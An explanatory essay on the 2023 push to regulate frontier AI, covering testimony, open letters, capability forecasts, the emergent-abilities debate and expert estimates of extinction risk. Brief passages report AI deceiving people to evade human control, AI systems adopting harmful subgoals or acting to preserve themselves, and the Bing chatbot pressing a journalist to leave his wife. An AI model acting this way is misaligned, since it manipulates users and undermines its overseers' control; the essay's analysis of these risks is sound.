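# Calls to regulate frontier AI in 2023 and the case for urgency

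## Who called for regulation in 2023 and what they argued

In 2023, leaders of AI companies, researchers, legislators and governments called for states to regulate the most capable AI systems, and many of them said there was little time to act. The calls came after OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot, which writes text and computer code on request, had more than 100 million users by early February, faster growth than any earlier consumer application. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model that also accepted images as input.

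The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the senators to plead for regulation (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Two weeks after the hearing, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023).

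### The terms of the debate

Most of the people calling for regulation had foundation models in mind. A developer trains a foundation model on broad data, and others can adapt it to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are a familiar example. Training usually begins with the simple task of predicting the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text, and the resulting model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. A single model may therefore end up in many products that its developer did not plan.

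*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included a model that lets a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and a model that evades human control by deception. The 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, granted that the models then in use did not appear to have such capabilities. They wrote "could" because nobody could reliably predict which model would be the first dangerous one, and they wanted safety duties to begin before anyone knew. They left out narrow systems, such as a drug-discovery program that produced over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons, because they thought existing law should already deal with people who build dangerous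 tools on purpose.

The white paper also acknowledges that its definition of frontier AI is too imprecise to put in a statute. One rough way to draw the line is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A footnote offers a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than any developer had used by then. Compute is only a stand-in for capability, since better data and algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less of it.

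Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes those numbers, and anyone with the hardware can then run the model and change it. This matters for regulation because a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023 but far less to run. Meta, the owner of Facebook, unintentionally provided an example in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites. Researchers at Stanford University then adapted LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600.

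Binding regulation imposes legal duties that an authority or a court can enforce, whereas a voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. No American statute required those tests, so a competitor could have skipped them.

The year's main events mix new models, appeals, promises and government acts:

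| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta announces LLaMA |
| 14 March | OpenAI introduces GPT-4; Anthropic, a rival company, introduces its model Claude |
| 28 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter, which bears the date 22 March |
| 30 March | Auto-GPT appears, a free program that has a language model pursue a goal through a series of sub-tasks |
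| 16 May | Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus testify in the US Senate |
| 30 May | AI executives and researchers sign the extinction statement |
| July | Anderljung and colleagues publish their proposals for frontier AI |
| 21 July | Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
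| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety |
| 8–9 December | European Union negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act, a binding law |

### The shared argument

No single document of 2023 sets out the whole case for urgent regulation. It has to be pieced together from the letters, the testimony and the policy papers, and some who wanted regulation would have rejected a line or two of it. Roughly, it runs:

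1. AI capabilities are advancing fast.
2. The harm from more capable systems could be catastrophic.
3. Waiting for proof of that harm would mean acting too late.
4. Companies will not restrain themselves enough.

Therefore governments must act now.

The speed of AI progress was the least disputed point at the Senate hearing. Senator Josh Hawley observed that the subcommittee could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet reached public notice. There was less agreement about catastrophe than the shared vocabulary suggests, and a listener could have concluded that the danger was unemployment, election fraud or human extinction. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had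 jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" in a number of possible ways.

People also had different reasons for not waiting. The senators drew mostly on the experience of social media. In 1996, Congress largely shielded internet platforms from liability for what their users post, through Section 230. Durbin recalled that officials wanted to give a new industry breathing space, and he did not want to repeat the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, gave a much more drastic reason in TIME magazine. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that humanity could not learn from a failed first attempt at superhuman AI because nobody would survive it. The social media lesson can be right even if Yudkowsky is wrong,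 but it supports a weaker conclusion, since Congress can still legislate about social media, however late.

Calls for regulation questioned whether self-restraint by AI laboratories would be enough. The pause letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". Marcus said that OpenAI had been founded on a promise to work free of any need for financial return, but seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues were milder, calling self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to suffice.

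The argument for urgency depends on each of its premises. If companies could be relied on to hold back, voluntary commitments might be enough. If there were time to wait for proof, courts could deal with injuries after the fact. Hawley proposed something close to this when he asked why Congress should not simply let harmed people sue. If progress were slow, legislators could keep to their usual pace. The argument also assumes that government action would help, though its advocates seldom state this as a premise. Several of the senators doubted it. Durbin said the Senate was designed to slow things down, and Senator Peter Welch thought it impossible for Congress to keep up with technology. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Hawley complained of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes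 to serve the firms it is meant to control.

If all of this is granted, regulation is urgent, but "emergency" is a stronger claim. When a matter is urgent, delay does harm and governments should start now, by their normal means. In an emergency, the danger is so near, or so hard to reverse, that normal means are too slow and governments need extraordinary ones, such as a moratorium, a government-ordered halt to an activity. Calling AI an emergency therefore requires the extra premise that dangerous systems will probably arrive before ordinary lawmaking can produce a rule. Altman did not claim this. He wanted licences with a view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but he said AGI might take a long time and saw no reason not to train a successor to GPT-4. Marcus guessed that AGI was 50 years away. He had still signed the pause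 letter, "spiritually, not literally" as he put it, but he actually wanted to hold back release to something like 100 million people without outside review.

### Five camps

People who agreed that the matter was urgent disagreed about what to do, and a few public figures denied that it was urgent. The positions fall roughly into five camps.

- Halt development. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide end to large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres, and thought the six-month pause far too little; his organisation, MIRI, still calls for delaying superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports 50,000 signatures on a later letter for a moratorium on it.
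- License the most powerful models. Altman proposed an agency that could grant and withdraw permission for models above some threshold of capability, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a similar scheme.
- Regulate uses and leave the technology alone. This was IBM's position: the written testimony of Montgomery (2023), the company's chief privacy and trust officer, called regulating AI apart from its applications "a serious error".
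- Put present harms first. DAIR (2023), a research institute critical of the large AI companies, wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, and regarded talk of "powerful digital minds" as a distraction.
- Avoid new rules. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay of nearly 7,000 words on 6 June which, as described by Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, told people to stop "freaking out" because AI would save the world.

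The camps overlap. The pause letter belongs partly with the first camp, but it also asked for new regulatory authorities, audits, liability for harm and the tracking of large pools of computing power. A supporter of licensing could accept most of these. Marcus signed the letter and then recommended to the Senate a safety review before wide release, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's.

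OpenAI and IBM disagreed about where the danger from AI arises. Montgomery held that AI is a tool and that the law should apply where the technology meets people, with the strictest duties on the riskiest uses, such as elections. *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, an IBM guide for legislators introduced by Montgomery, Rossi and New, likewise recommended that policymakers focus on those who deploy AI systems. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool will write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to see how a rule about uses could separate the two in advance. Anderljung and colleagues reached a similar view for a different reason. If a model's dangerous abilities can go undetected until after release, rules for a few sensitive sectors will not cover people who find those abilities elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on use-based rules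 alone but a much weaker objection to having them, and the white paper itself called sector-specific regulation valuable. Montgomery also conceded, when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her on whether such tools should need a licence, that some of them potentially should.

Smaller companies worried instead that regulation would favour OpenAI. In Tech Brew's *AI industry split over OpenAI’s call for regulation*, Arijit Sengupta, who runs the business software firm Aible, said Altman's testimony made sense as an attempt "to close the door behind you". Gil Perry of the start-up D-ID favoured more regulation in general but expected Altman to be the first to get a licence. Altman had told the senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that start-ups and open-source projects should have room to work. That answers the complaint for firms content to build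 small models, but a newcomer trying to catch up with OpenAI would still have to get a licence.

The dispute between the pause letter and the present-harms camp was the most bitter, though in some respects they disagreed the least. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, among its evidence. Margaret Mitchell, one of that paper's authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Yet DAIR endorsed the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media, agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, and wrote that it was "indeed time to act". Its case did not depend on proving a future catastrophe, because it held that companies were already taking artists' work, traumatising the workers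 who filter models' outputs and concentrating power in a few hands. It therefore wanted companies to have to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products put out.

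## The argument that AI was advancing faster than expected

In 2023, advocates of regulation argued that AI was improving quickly and that it was improving faster than informed people had predicted, often without distinguishing the two claims. The second matters more for urgency because a legislature can plan for rapid progress if forecasts are roughly right, but any timetable based on those forecasts will be late if progress keeps outpacing them.

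Senator Blumenthal opened the May hearing with a recording of what sounded like his own voice reading a statement. Voice-cloning software had produced the audio from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT wrote the script. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Senator Durbin then asked whether AI was a quantitative or a qualitative change in technology, and added that the experts he had heard from thought it was qualitative. AI researchers were already debating a technical version of that question.

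### The evidence offered in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, in 2020. MMLU, a common test for such models, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects such as mathematics, history and law, and guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored about 44%. Less than three years later, GPT-4 scored 86%, close to the roughly 90% that the test's makers estimated for human experts.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5, the model before it, scored around the bottom 10%. The GPT-4 ranking was too high. Eric Martínez pointed out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. He put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile of a more ordinary group, which was still a big improvement on GPT-3.5.

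Anderljung and colleagues put their evidence on forecasts in a footnote. Much of it goes back to Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had paid professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best result on MATH, a collection of school competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, but DeepMind's Chinchilla scored almost 68%, above even their forecast for June 2023. Steinhardt added that the forecasters had expected faster progress than he had, and that he probably expected faster progress than the typical machine-learning researcher.

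The footnote also cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who had bet that no AI would get top marks on most of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterms in January 2023, and GPT-4 earned an A two months later.

A list of occasions when AI beat the forecasts is not a fair sample of forecasts. Steinhardt's contest is better evidence because he fixed the questions in advance, but there were only four, and on one of them image classifiers proved less resistant to deliberately misleading inputs than forecasters had expected. AI systems that are more capable than forecast but less robust are a greater worry for safety.

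Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He soon gave a new range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He explained his reasoning to MIT Technology Review. The brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most a trillion or so, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. Hinton suggested that these models may therefore have a better way of learning than the brain does. His argument was influential in 2023 mainly because a researcher of his standing had changed his mind. It is a conjecture, and knowing many facts is only one part of intelligence.

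### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Developers can predict a language model's loss quite well before they train it. Loss is roughly the error the model makes when predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. Individual skills are harder to predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

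Plots of test scores against training compute showed sharp improvements on some tests. GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did substantially better.

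Such a pattern can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed the test even at full size. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed with the same general design and about five times the compute of the largest models that had failed.

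Anderljung and colleagues based their "unexpected capabilities problem" partly on this research. The problem was one reason they wanted safety duties to begin before anyone knew a model was dangerous. They added that capabilities can also be unexpected without emergence, because users keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, for instance by asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine.

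### Whether the jumps are real

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer earns credit only if all k of its tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^k. In their illustration, loss falls as the number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative, which makes p equal to exp(−(N/c)^α). As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1, but when k is large, p^k stays near zero until p is close to 1, so the score can appear to jump.

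For an answer of ten tokens the arithmetic looks like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, the exact-match score rises from about 11% to 60%. The middle column falls steadily over the same range. A model with 0.6% true accuracy will more often than not score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it can appear to have no ability when it has a little.

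Schaeffer and his co-authors admitted that token errors are not independent, then tested whether the explanation held anyway. They had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the outputs by exact match, the longer answers showed the familiar leap. When they scored the same outputs by the number of changes needed to reach the right answer, the leap disappeared. When they kept exact match but added many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked through BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there had appeared under just two scoring rules, both of them all-or-nothing.

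Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". The institute's article suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about this aspect of AI.

That went too far. Anderljung and colleagues had already answered that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since people judge a self-driving car by whether it crashes. Jason Wei, the original paper's lead author, similarly argued that if a user asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but the user wants 38. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei also wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that anybody could use the smooth measures to predict the jumps before they happened. This seems to be the central issue, because a smooth curve that an analyst draws only after seeing the big model gives no warning of a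 jump.

Schaeffer's own later work supports Wei here. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the log of the probability that a model gives the right answer tracked training compute closely for about 90% of the questions. That share dropped to about 40% when they compared the right answer only with the listed wrong answers, as a multiple-choice test does. Predicting a score therefore also requires predicting how much probability the model will put on each wrong answer, which fluctuates as models grow. Switching to a smoother scoring rule did not restore the close relationship with compute.

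*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that the smoother rule, the Brier score, is also flawed, because it can improve without a model learning anything about the questions. The score measures squared error, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always bets everything on option A averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% averages 0.75, though neither model knows anything about the answers. Some of the smooth improvement that made the jumps vanish may be of this kind.

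Later studies have also found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and transcription from the phonetic alphabet among them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that small models gave to the correct next token during training. It stayed near zero and then rose sharply, which exact-match scoring cannot explain because the measure is continuous. Ten copies of the same model, differing only in their random starting values, learned a simple repetition task at quite different times, and some of the smallest models never learned it. The jump came when parts of the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version from earlier in training brought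 out much of the skill early. These models had at most 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and the study is more about jumps during training than jumps from one model to the next.

The mirage paper was right about much of the early evidence but wrong, or at least premature, as a reason to stop worrying about surprises. It removes the idea that scale adds abilities by some mysterious leap, but predicting those abilities remains roughly as hard as before. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It also notes that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, which would help only partly, because this can hold even when nobody can list those abilities beforehand.

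The dispute over whether progress is smooth matters less to the case for urgency than both sides tended to assume. Progress can be fast whether or not it is smooth, and a model that goes from 11% to 60% on a ten-step task has become far more useful to its user, for good or ill, even if the underlying improvement was gradual. Good prediction would weaken the case for urgency, because governments could then wait for a known warning level, but nobody had a method for this in 2023. The uncertainty most directly supports testing each new model before release, which is a much weaker measure than a halt.

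### What AI researchers expected

A few famous people changing their minds is weak evidence of what a whole field thinks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey sent in October 2023 to researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitation offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting people with strong opinions.

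The central question defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

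"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. On average, they gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A nearly identical survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. That date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

These dates are uncertain, partly because they depended on how the survey asked the question. Half the respondents were given a probability and asked for the year, while the other half were given a year and asked for the probability. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Answers also differed between tasks and occupations. Respondents' 50% date for machines being able to do every human job was 2116, about 70 years after their date for every task, though the two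 events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They also warn that AI researchers have no special skill in forecasting.

The shift between surveys is better evidence than the forecast dates themselves, because the wording of the questions hardly changed. Even the question framing that produced the later forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with a combined figure of 37 in 2022. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. The shift may partly reflect the mood after ChatGPT's release. Researchers had apparently revised their forecasts for the distant goal far more than for the steps towards it. Among 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year.

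The survey can support quite different timetables. Legislators planning for the 50% date had more than two decades, but those planning for the 10% date had about four years, and major laws can take that long.

### Marcus and LeCun

The prominent sceptics of 2023 denied that AI was moving towards general intelligence, though not that it had advanced. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. At the Senate hearing, he said that AGI was not close, and that in 20 years people would look back on systems that were unreliable, could not really plan and had limited reasoning. The 50 years he mentioned in an answer about jobs was a round figure, more a supposition than a worked-out forecast. He still wanted regulation soon, because he thought unreliable systems in wide use were dangerous in themselves.

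Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, made a more technical objection. In a talk at New York University in March 2023, he argued that language models that write one token at a time are doomed. If each token has a chance e of leaving the set of acceptable answers, a text of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. In December, CNBC reported that LeCun expected AI to reach the level of a cat or a dog years before it reached the level of a human.

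LeCun's formula also underlies the mirage paper, in which Schaeffer and his co-authors used it to show how small gains per token turn into large gains on whole answers. LeCun used it to argue that long answers must fail. His conclusion also assumes that e stays about the same and that a model never recovers from a mistake. Long answers become possible if developers keep reducing e, or if the model can check and correct its work.

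### The forecasts against the record to 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest comparison because the 2023 survey asked about it and the answers are easy to check. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that independent experts confirmed the proof the next day, and that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved with AI since September.

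The Riemann proof does not meet the survey question's strict condition, "without more input from humans". According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Even so, three years later, the forecast of 27 years looks far too long.

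The proof also counts against LeCun's formula, under which long outputs are hopeless because one mistake spoils everything after it. That assumption does not hold where a machine can check the work. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument and reject any that does not follow.

Benchmark scores rose just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its top tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

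AI performance is more uneven on work that is less like a mathematics problem. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Marcus's complaint about reliability therefore still has some merit, but the doubling of the completion rate in seven months is evidence against the idea that progress has hit a wall.

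It is unclear whether all this means that general intelligence is near. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports this remark but also raises the opposite possibility, that this ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so models could prove great theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

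Expert forecasts have not shifted sharply towards the present either. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. These dates are much sooner than Marcus's 50 years but later than 2043, the end of Hinton's range. Given how forecasters did on MATH in 2022 and on open problems in 2023, there is some reason to suspect that their dates are too late again, at least for work that a machine can check.

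Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would question the value of such dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

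If they are right, AI was advancing fast in 2023, but legislators could infer less from that than it seemed about how soon society would feel the results. Governments would have much more time to respond on matters such as employment, where the effects depend on thousands of firms reorganising their work, than on deliberate misuse, because a single attacker can use a new model without waiting for institutions to adapt.

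## The argument that the harm could be catastrophic

Rapid progress makes regulation urgent only if the resulting systems could do serious damage. In 2023, advocates of regulation warned that people could use AI to kill on a large scale, or could lose control of AI systems altogether. They had some early test results on the misuse of biology, but their case that AI could cause human extinction rested on theoretical argument and expert opinion.

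### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, as it should with other dangers to whole societies, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested that the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* be one sentence instead of a long letter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. People who disagreed about the nature of the danger, or about what to do, could all sign something so short. The preamble also gave a social reason for the statement: experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list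 of signatories would let them see how many others shared it. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private.

The organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known researchers, including Hinton, and it then reached the major AI laboratories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal signed, but LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not. Some signatories had worked on the other two dangers, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

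The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about priority. Someone could sign the statement while thinking that extinction from AI was much less likely than another pandemic, because a small chance of killing everyone may deserve as much effort as a large chance of killing some people. The press release's headline went further than the statement by making a claim about the size of the risk, which it put "on Scale with Nuclear War".

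DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence did not specify the risks, their severity, the remedies or who should carry them out. It also gave no date for the danger, which is a serious omission in an argument for urgency, because a danger 50 years away can be a global priority without requiring a new law this year.

Governments also have experience with pandemics and nuclear weapons that they lack with AI catastrophes. They can study past outbreaks and count warheads, but no AI system has ever come close to causing human extinction, so nobody can estimate that risk from past frequency. Hendrycks noted that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that institutions to deal with AI should exist before they are needed. This is a reasonable argument for building institutions early, but it cannot establish how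 likely a catastrophe is.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Researchers who warned of extinction did not always explain how it would happen, but Bengio described four routes, which DW summarised. A malicious person could instruct an AI system to do harm. Developers could describe a goal badly, so that the system pursues something they did not want. A system with a harmless goal could adopt harmful intermediate goals to reach it. Competition among AI systems could favour those that act to preserve themselves, much as natural selection does among animals.

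Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had spent a decade on the problem of badly described goals. Engineers usually build a machine to achieve a given objective as well as possible. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing that objective. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold.

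Language models add a difficulty because nobody writes down their objectives. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, argued that a model trained to imitate human writing may also learn the goals behind it. People write to persuade, to sell things or to win somebody's love, and a model that imitates them well may start to pursue the same goals when a conversation triggers them. Russell's example was an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist for pages that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

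The Bing conversation fits Russell's theory, but it could also be explained by the model drifting into the style of romantic fiction. Russell wrote only that language models may be forming objectives and that nobody can find out what they are. His argument shows that developers do not understand their systems well enough to rule the danger out, but it does not show that the danger is likely.

### How likely AI researchers thought it was

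The 2023 survey of AI researchers that is often quoted for its timelines also included questions about human extinction. Respondents first divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each then answered one of three differently worded extinction questions. The results below come from both the preprint by Grace and colleagues and the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

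| What respondents estimated the chance of | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
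| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI in general gave 5%. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably explains the difference. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

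The choice of respondents makes an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a question nearly identical to the survey's, gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event started. These people had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so they were not a typical group.

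Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the same worry about the AI researchers, of whom only 15% had replied. The lead researcher answered in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods. Some evidence supports her. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so committed worriers cannot have made up much of the sample. Those who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities, but this could mean that thinking about the risks makes people see the danger, or that frightened people think about them more.

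The same researchers were not, on the whole, alarmed:

- 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.
- 35% would have felt most optimistic with slower progress over the next five years, and 39% with faster progress.
- 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.
- 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

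A researcher can hold all of these views without contradiction. Most respondents apparently thought an extinction-level outcome was unlikely but plausible enough to be worth working on.

Even the lowest estimate would be intolerable in some other industries. Russell told the Senate that nuclear reactor designs originally had to limit major core accidents to one in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to one in 10 million years. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is roughly one chance in 20,000 per year. The accident would be much worse than a reactor failure, and its estimated annual probability is about 500 times the current limit Russell gave for reactors.

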